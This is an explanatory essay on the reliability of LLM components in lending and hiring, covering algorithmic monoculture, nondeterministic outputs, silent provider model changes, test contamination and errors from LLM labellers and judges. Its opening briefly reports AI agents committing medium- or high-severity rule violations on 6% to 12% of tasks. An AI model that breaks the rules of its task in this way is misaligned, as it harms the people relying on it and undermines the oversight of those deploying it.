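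Falling averages provide little reassurance because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, which cites their detailed results, GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

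The complaint that experiments are unrealistic is weakest for errors caused by rare combinations of circumstances. A combination that affects one applicant in 5,000 will affect about 200 in a million, and researchers may find it only by deliberately testing strange cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about deployment is the strongest, because limits on use can reduce the damage even if nobody knows how often the error occurs. The bank could prevent the LLM from creating fraud records, or require a clerk to find the original document before any such record counts against an applicant. Rabanser and colleagues similarly think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

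These limits work only at run time, when there is a particular output to block. They cannot undo bad labels, which the bank has to find before it trains the classifier.

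## The case that the danger comes from many systems sharing a few models

Comparing an LLM with the clerks it replaces helps one bank decide whether to use it, but a third view is that the danger comes from many banks relying on the same LLM. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can borrow elsewhere if other banks judge differently. If they all use the same LLM, they may all make the same mistake, even if each bank's system passed its own tests and makes fewer errors than its clerks did.

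Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model.

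The wider definition suits generative components. If five banks have the same LLM label their old case notes, and it marks agreed payment breaks as defaults, five separately trained classifiers will learn the same mistake. The banks may not know they used the same LLM.

### The shut-out calculation

Take a qualified person who applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects such applicants 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this person is

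0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

If the five employers make identical errors, a qualified applicant wrongly rejected by one is rejected by all five, and the chance of this is 30%. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, all five employers would reject 24 if their errors were independent and 3,000 if their errors were identical.

Both cases produce 15,000 wrongful rejections out of 50,000 applications, but identical errors concentrate those rejections on fewer people. An employer cannot detect this concentration by testing its own system, because its error rate is 30% either way.

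This can happen even when employers' systems are only partly shared. Suppose one common flaw makes all five reject the same 15% of qualified applicants, and each employer also makes independent errors on the rest, for a total error rate of 30%. Just over 15% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all five, about 60 times as many as if all the errors were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. They used this measure to test whether shared training data concentrates errors, including in a test on records of 1,000 German credit contracts. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their average error rates were almost identical. However, one model predicted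 whether a loan was good or bad and the other whether it was above a certain size, so the models did not represent rival lenders.

Sharing an underlying model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In tests on text, errors were most concentrated when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. This suggests that how each firm adapts a shared LLM matters, as well as which LLM it buys.

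Bommasani and colleagues argue that being shut out everywhere is a different kind of harm from a single refusal. Someone who cannot get any job or credit loses the ability to take part in society as an equal. They accept that some people should be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

Monoculture can also hurt the firms themselves. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

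If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the list the first firm used. If the algorithm has underrated a good candidate, nobody reassesses that candidate, whereas a second firm with a separate evaluator would form its own opinion.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, one could switch to its own evaluator without doing worse. If its rival then switched too, the first firm would gain, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore hire better people, on average, with their own evaluators than with the shared algorithm. If the algorithm became very slightly more accurate, each firm would prefer it whatever the other did, but both would still do better if neither used it.

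The losses in the examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms used human evaluators. The loss disappears when the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans. It also disappears under some assumptions about errors in the rankings.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when any number of firms each act in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best achievable with the available advice. This holds if every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly, and the guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased. In theory, then, employers have only modest reason to worry about monoculture, and the stronger case for concern is about applicants.

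### Do different LLMs make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 LLMs to 12,032 questions. Accurate models agree on many right answers, so the researchers compared each pair of models only on the questions both got wrong.

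In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

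Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who took the same test would probably also agree more often than chance. The measure also doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, which the shut-out calculation depends on. Overlap in models' errors can also distort the scores an LLM judge gives to other models.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 LLMs rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed their top 25% of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used an LLM picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used a single LLM, they would interview the same 25% and reject the other 75%.

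Some of those 20% were probably unsuited to the job, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion. In a further simulation where employers had to fill their vacancies, they did best with the newest LLMs from different companies. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Post-training and older applicants

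Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which LLMs start to agree. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from different developers.

In each test, the researchers gave a model a job vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to call for interview. They changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, making eight versions of the candidate. The younger versions were 22 to 35 years old and the older ones 45 to 58. Each model judged 760 pairs of candidates across 76 occupations and was given every version 20 times, half of them with the altered candidate listed first.

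Post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Shifts by race and sex were less consistent.

A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. If each model independently put half the candidates below that threshold, about 1% would be excluded. The rate after post-training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

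Most of the overall rise in agreement came from post-trained models giving more weight to skills, degrees and previous jobs, so they agreed more about who was better qualified. Agreement unrelated to race, sex or age rose about four times as much as agreement in bias. The age gap is harder to justify, since the older and younger versions of a candidate had the same qualifications.

"Excluded" also has a narrower meaning here than in the shut-out calculation, because all ten models compared the candidate with the same single rival. Someone who loses to one strong rival might beat the competition for the next job. The base models are also a poor stand-in for human recruiters, because part of their disagreement comes from judging qualifications badly.

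### Evidence from real employers

Neither experiment followed anyone through a real job search. Employers write their own instructions for an LLM, combine its ratings with other information and usually interview people before hiring them. These steps could reduce the agreement between models, or leave it intact if recruiters simply accept the ratings.

The best real-world evidence concerns classifiers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and one of the vendor's 555 models recommended whether to consider them for the position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. At the average rejection rate of 42%, four independent decisions would have rejected roughly 3% of them every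 time. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is also more than chance would produce.

The vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against an applicant at several employers. A borrower's credit file can likewise count against them at several lenders, whether or not an LLM is involved.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce. However, its designers had made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which the pymetrics data did not measure, so some of the extra rejections in that data may reflect sensible agreement about who could do the job.

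None of these studies followed loan applicants from bank to bank. Lenders already use similar credit records, so a study of LLMs in lending would have to separate any new agreement between lenders' decisions from the agreement that already existed.

### Fixed jobs, human bias and common audits

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the most thorough reply. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started much of this research. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who is left out. Monoculture can also help those who are hired. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked more when all the firms used one LLM, because the favoured applicants could choose between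 several offers.

This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for lending. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm takes everyone above a fixed score, more people succeed when the algorithms differ. A bank that lends to anyone with a default probability below 15% works much like this, at least until it runs short of money.

Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that human decisions are independent. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so the 0.24% in the shut-out calculation is too optimistic for hiring without algorithms. But human bias also varies between employers. They cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one of those firms treated unfairly had a better chance elsewhere.

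A shared model may be easier to check, since auditors can trace many outcomes to one ranking. If a developer corrected the age bias in a popular LLM, older applicants would benefit at every firm that used it. But a fault the audit missed would also reach all those firms, and a single audit cannot cover every way they use the model. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match. To find people whom every firm rejects, regulators would also have to link individuals' results across firms, which privacy rules may prevent.

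### Restoring variety

Firms can reduce exclusion by randomly selecting some rejected applications for a second review. Suppose the five employers with identical errors each send a random 20% of their rejected applications to a recruiter who recognises every qualified applicant. The share of qualified people rejected by all five falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 10%. To get this result, the employers must draw their samples separately, and their recruiters must read many applications from unqualified people. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a random chance, but this scheme uses chance only to decide which applications are reviewed again.

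Another option is to combine several algorithms into one shared system. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms selected slightly better candidates when they all used the average of their independent estimates than when each used its own, and both methods beat a single shared estimate. Averaging the outputs of several LLMs would help less if the LLMs make the same mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from discovering errors. In their simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared all its information, because an early run of bad luck could put the whole group off the better option. Similarly, if every bank refuses people who have had payment breaks, no bank will learn whether they would repay. Lending to a few of them at random would help banks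 find out, but the lending bank would bear the cost of any defaults, while much of the benefit would go to future applicants.

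## Can a generative component be tested and kept stable?

If generative components are an ordinary engineering risk, a bank should be able to test one before launch and rely on the result afterwards. A bank can mostly do this with a classifier, because the same input gives the same score every time, the model does not change until the bank retrains it, and the bank knows which loans it kept out of training for testing. A bank that uses a hosted LLM to read payslips at run time cannot count on any of these three conditions.

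### Varying answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The probabilities from which an LLM picks its next fragment of text come from scores, written *z*, and the pick is random. A setting called *temperature* (T) controls how strongly it favours high scores:

P(fragment i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all fragments j)

For the applicant who is paid £1,500 twice a month, suppose "3,000" scores two points higher than "1,500" and these are the only candidates. The LLM records the right income 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring fragment, so the answer should never change.

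In practice the output can still vary, because computers round the results of additions, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Rerunning exactly the same batch gives the same output, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, but a customer can't control who else is using the server.

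The lab sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 text fragments (tokens). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the response.

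These switches happen when two fragments are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on 32,640 steps, both alone and in batches of 32. The top choice changed at 62 steps (0.19%), and the two leading scores were almost equal at all of them. A clear payslip is therefore fairly safe. But if a payslip supports two readings about equally well, the applicant's default probability could come out at 10% or 20%, on either side of the bank's cut-off, depending on how busy the provider's servers are.

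Long answers give more chances for a switch. At 0.19% per step, an answer of 300 fragments would have a 43% chance of at least one, if the steps were independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to school maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions before they trained the model to be more decisive. Variation also depended on input length. At one length the scores never changed, but at a slightly shorter one they changed in over half the steps for some batch sizes. A bank that tested documents of only one length could wrongly conclude that its component was stable.

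Different wording is often harmless, but accuracy can vary too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems in a set of 30. The two models that answered more directly varied by less than 2 points.

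In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) repeated bank-style tasks 16 times each. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical outputs every time, but only 12.5% of the outputs from a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, matched. They conclude that such large models are unsuitable for regulated work. That conclusion is too strong, because Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice that size by fixing the order in which it adds numbers. Also, 16 matching runs from a small model can't rule out a different answer one time in six. Khatchadourian and Franco's comparison of tasks is more useful to a bank. When they raised the temperature to 0.2, database queries stayed the same, but only 25% to 75% of answers to questions about documents stayed the same.

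Some models don't offer temperature 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a trial in which LLMs graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, gave 65% of the students the same score every time. GPT-5, which the researchers could not set below temperature 1, did so for 13%. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature of 0 without an error message but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

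A bank can still estimate the average error rate of a component whose answers vary if it tests the component under the same conditions as live use. Investigating a complaint is harder, because rerunning the applicant's payslip may not reproduce the error. Banks normally replicate a model's output as part of validation, but *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) warns that randomness can make full replication impossible. The bank therefore has to store each output when the LLM produces it.

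### Silent model changes

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released a few months apart and found substantial shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Even a change of format can break a pipeline. If the LLM starts writing an income as "£3,000 a month" instead of "3000", a script may reject it or read it as 3. But OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the comparison shows how much an update can matter and provides little evidence of how often providers make changes that customers don't know about.

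In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked whether hosted models changed while their names stayed the same. Every hour for over four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which customers reach particular hosted models). They requested a one-token reply, a word or part of a word, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. Because batching makes these probabilities vary from hour to hour, the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps.

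They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a bank would have to repeat its tests about once a year without being told when. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace return the probabilities it needs.

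*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output text. It searches for prompts on which two fragments are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model usually makes it favour one. The prompts that make outputs unstable are therefore the best ones for detecting a change. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

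A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which would barely change the averages. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this, which looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give.

Suppliers can change a model's behaviour by accident. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's responses in August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). At the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. In April 2026 the company instructed its coding assistant to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who used the models directly were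 unaffected. Anthropic missed the drop at first despite having full access to its own system, so a bank with a few hundred test payslips would probably miss one of that size too.

### Test cases the model has already seen

LLMs learn from text collected across the web, which may include a test and its answers. A model's score on that test then partly reflects memorized answers. Suppose 30% of the cases in a test appeared in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 90% of the new ones. It scores 93%, so the bank expects seven errors in every 100 new payslips but gets ten.

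Public tests are the most likely to be in an LLM's training data. A bank's own payslips are unlikely to be there, unless staff have sent them to a provider that trains on customers' material. Tests on old loans can also be distorted by information about later events. An LLM that assesses a 2019 application from an airline worker may have been trained on text about the pandemic that followed. If so, its results on past loans will overstate how well it predicts the outcomes of new ones. The bank's classifier has no information about the pandemic unless someone included it in a column of the data.

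The safest test uses private cases that are more recent than the model's training data. Such a test can become outdated when the model is replaced, because the new model has usually learned from later text. Testers can also change the names and amounts in familiar cases and see whether the score falls. A fall may indicate memorisation but doesn't prove it. The medical models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when irrelevant details changed, which could be explained by either memorisation or fragile reasoning.

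### Errors too rare to find in a test

The figure of 15,000 test applications for an error that affects one in 5,000 comes from a general rule. If a component fails independently on a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* test cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/p. A bank that finds no failures in *n* cases can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank needs roughly 4,700 cases.

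The test cases must also resemble those the component will process. A test on 3,000 payslips from the same payroll software may cover only one layout. If 2% of the test cases, or 60, are self-employed applicants, a perfect result shows only that the failure rate for this group is below 5%.

Speech transcription shows why the small groups matter. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false association. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These speakers tend to pause for longer, and recordings with more silence produced more inventions. The tests date from 2023, so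 the 1% rate may not hold for current models.

A bank that transcribed its calls could easily miss such a gap if its test included few people with speech disorders.

The same formula applies to classifiers, but an analyst can also read a simple classifier's weights. For an LLM, test cases provide most of the available evidence, and the results apply only to the model tested, so a changed model needs a new test. Retesting takes little work for payslips, because the bank can keep the correct incomes on file and compare the model's answers with them automatically. But someone has to read each new summary of an applicant's letter, which takes 250 hours for 3,000 summaries at five minutes each.

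### Remedies and what they leave

The usual defence against silent changes is to request a fixed version of the model. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) also advises firms to rerun their tests after any change and to record the version and settings with every output. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers and found that all of them offered versioned names, but only five documented versions that customers could hold fixed. Providers can change the model behind other names. The model behind "deepseek-chat", for example, went through ten releases in 19 months.

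None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety tests. This is more a choice than a technical limit, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code computed from its contents. Even a model version that never changed wouldn't have protected customers from infrastructure bugs like Anthropic's, and it doesn't prevent rounding differences. Providers also retire old versions, so the bank then has to choose a new model and test again.

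A bank that runs an open model on its own machines controls when the model changes. It can also remove the rounding differences, but Thinking Machines Lab's fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in widely available software. More precise arithmetic is an alternative. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no switches with 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computation. But new hardware can still alter the answers, and a self-hosted model that gives consistent answers can still misread payslips as badly as a hosted one.

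Restricting the output to a number or a choice from a list leaves less room for answers to vary. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which five hosted models that choose between options each received the same 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. A fixed format also stops the LLM from returning a paragraph of caveats that breaks the next script. It can't stop the LLM from halving an income, because £1,500 is still a valid entry. It can also cause errors if the form has no "unreadable" option, because the LLM then has to enter a value even when it can't read the input.

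With such an option, the LLM can pass doubtful cases to a clerk. Suppose it misreads 1% of payslips and refers 5% of all payslips to clerks, including 70% of those it would have misread. If the clerks correct these, the error rate falls to 0.3%. The bank could also run each payslip through the LLM three times and refer it when the answers differ, which catches many near-ties. Neither method catches errors that the LLM makes confidently every time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three LLMs picked out significant genes from experimental data and gave almost identical answers on every run, yet some of those answers had no genes in common with the results of a standard statistical program.

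The remaining remedy is to keep checking after launch. Live cases are new to the model, so contamination matters much less, and staff can compare a payslip with the recorded income the same day. If staff check 50 random payslips a week and a silent change raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. One error is only weak evidence of a change, since the old model would have produced at least one in about 22% of weeks, but several in a week would be strong evidence. The bank could use automatic monitoring with near-tied prompts to decide when to check more payslips.

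Random checks are far slower at finding rare faults. A bank that checked 50 payslips a week would find an error that affects one applicant in 5,000 about once in two years. If it handled 1,000 applications a week, it would have made the error about 20 times by then, and might already have moved to another model.

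## Can generative models replace human labellers and graders?

A bank that checks 50 payslips a week needs someone to supply the correct incomes. To save time and money, many organisations have an LLM produce the labels, or have an LLM judge grade the outputs. If the bank does this, it measures its system against answers some of which are wrong, and it can't tell from the measurements which ones.

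### How labelling errors create a false difference

Suppose a website wants to know whether abuse is more common in one of two groups of posts. Each group has 10,000 posts, 20% of which are abusive. A model labels them all and catches 90% of the abusive posts in both groups. But it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in group A and 10% in group B, perhaps because the posts in group B contain slang that looks hostile.

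*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate that such a model reports:

reported rate = true rate × share of abuse caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless posts flagged

Group A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%

Group B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 26%

With 100 posts in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four points, and a careful analyst would ignore it. With 10,000 in each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.8 to 5.2 points, so the analyst would call the difference highly significant. A million posts in each group would narrow the interval to between 3.9 and 4.1 points. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for labelling errors, so more data only makes the false gap look more certain.

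The same thing can happen when an LLM labels loans from a bank's old case notes. Self-employed borrowers take more payment breaks, and if this leads the LLM to mark 10% of their repaid loans as defaults, compared with 5% for employees, self-employed people will look riskier than they are. The labels could still be well over 90% accurate overall.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a comparison is sound only if the labelling error rate is the same in every group compared. In a drug safety study, for instance, an LLM that searches medical records for side effects would have to miss the same share of them among patients who took the drug as among those who didn't. Because leading LLMs disagree with one another, the size and direction of any false gap between the groups can depend on which LLM the researcher used.

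Anyone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − share of harmless posts flagged) / (share of abuse caught − share of harmless posts flagged)

For group B, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, which is correct. But an analyst who measured the false alarm rate only in group A and used that 5% for both groups would get 20% for group A and 24.7% for group B. The false gap would grow from 4 points to 4.7.

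Error rates taken from other data can be very inaccurate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two models to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of difficult photographs. Correcting the models' counts with error rates from four related image sets gave estimates of the share of wrong labels that ranged from 37% to 58%. Using error rates measured against human labels gave 40%, close to the 36% found from the human labels alone.

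Wrong labels can also make a working component worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt-improvement process that deleted correct compliance rules because they conflicted with a wrong label.

### How often machine labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this matters. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. From these they drew up 2,361 comparisons that a researcher might plausibly test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each comparison with human labels and again with labels from 18 LLMs, using five to seven prompts per task, for a total of 13 million LLM labels.

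A conclusion counted as wrong if the machine labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The results for some of the models were:

| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
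| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for comparisons with a real difference and one for comparisons without. By this measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The smallest models led to a wrong conclusion in half of cases, which is hardly better than labelling at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

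More accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but didn't prevent them. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. It was no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed closely, so a bank can't assume that an LLM will label case notes well just because its clerks find them easy.

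Prompt wording mattered little. The researchers could explain only 15% of the total variation, and the prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of that 15%. A better prompt can also help by raising accuracy, which they counted separately, but no style of prompt reliably prevented wrong conclusions.

However, someone who tries several prompts and models can often get whatever answer they want. For 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A bank that wanted to show its lending was fair could do the same without inventing any data. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further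 and proposes committing to an analysis before the LLM that will run it is released.

The 31% probably overstates the harm from using LLMs in particular. Many of the errors were in comparisons where the results from human labels were close to the threshold for statistical significance. A second team of human labellers would probably have changed some of those conclusions too. But errors were still common when the differences were clear.

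The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024. Larger models had lower risk, though going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five points. There appears to be no full replication with 2026 models, and narrower tests have had mixed results. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that LLMs could replace a human labeller only for certain categories and models, and that all the models were very poor at recognising an unclear answer. This would matter to a bank, since the main reason for having someone read case notes is that some are unclear.

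Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs as labellers. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and 48 of those 85 did not address validation. Kapania and colleagues found similarly light checking among developers.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Statisticians who distrust machine labels have a remedy that doesn't require throwing them away. *Prediction-powered inference*, published in the journal *Science* in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to measure the machine's error and then subtracts it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula:

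estimate = (1/N) × sum of mᵢ + (1/n) × sum of (hⱼ − mⱼ)

Here m is the machine's label and h the human's, with 1 for abuse and 0 for no abuse. The first sum covers the N posts that only the machine has labelled, and the second covers the n posts that both have labelled.

Suppose staff label 500 random posts from group B. The machine flags about 130 of them (26%) and the staff about 100 (20%), so the correction is minus six points and the corrected estimate is 20%. The same procedure lowers group A's figure from 22% to 20%, which removes the false gap between the groups. The method only requires that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. It works without knowing why the machine makes more mistakes on group B or assuming anything about its errors.

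The correction makes the estimate less precise because it depends on only 500 posts. The margin of error for the gap between the groups grows from 1.2 points either side to 3.7, which is still smaller than the 5 points the analyst would get from the human labels alone. An improved version gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative, which in this example reduces the margin to about 3.2 points.

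Suppose abuse really is three percentage points more common in group B. Even the improved version would miss the difference more than half the time. Uncorrected labels would show a gap almost every time, but they would also show one when none existed.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested two corrections of this kind. With as few as 100 human labels, one correction cut the rate of false differences to the expected 5%. But compared with simply mixing human and machine labels, the corrections increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used an LLM, although the overall risk was still about 20%.

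That result is odd, because in theory the weighted version can never be less precise than the human labels alone. One likely reason is that the analyst has to estimate the ideal weight from the same small sample.

Whether it is worth missing real differences to avoid false alarms depends on who each error harms. A scientist announcing a discovery wants to avoid reporting a difference that doesn't exist. But when a bank tests whether it wrongly refuses one group more often than another, missing a real difference lets the wrongful refusals continue, so a correction that makes this trade protects the bank better than its applicants.

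When human labels are very scarce, a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased but noisy one. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human sample to set plausible limits on the machine's error rates and then look for the best estimate within those limits. A version that treats cases differently according to the machine's confidence reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

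### How LLM judges go wrong

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped popularise LLM judges for open-ended answers, which simple programs couldn't score. These judges commonly score a single answer or pick the better of two. GPT-4's choices matched people's 80% to 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers now use such verdicts to compare models, reward them during training and filter synthetic data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026).

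The simplest known fault is *position bias*, in which a judge comparing two answers may prefer whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Testers can detect this by asking twice with the order swapped. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way, using pairs of answers of similar quality. The smallest model chose the same answer in both orders for less than 1% of pairs, which suggests that position decided nearly all its verdicts. Counting only the choices that stay the same when the order is swapped removes most of the problem but requires twice as many judgements.

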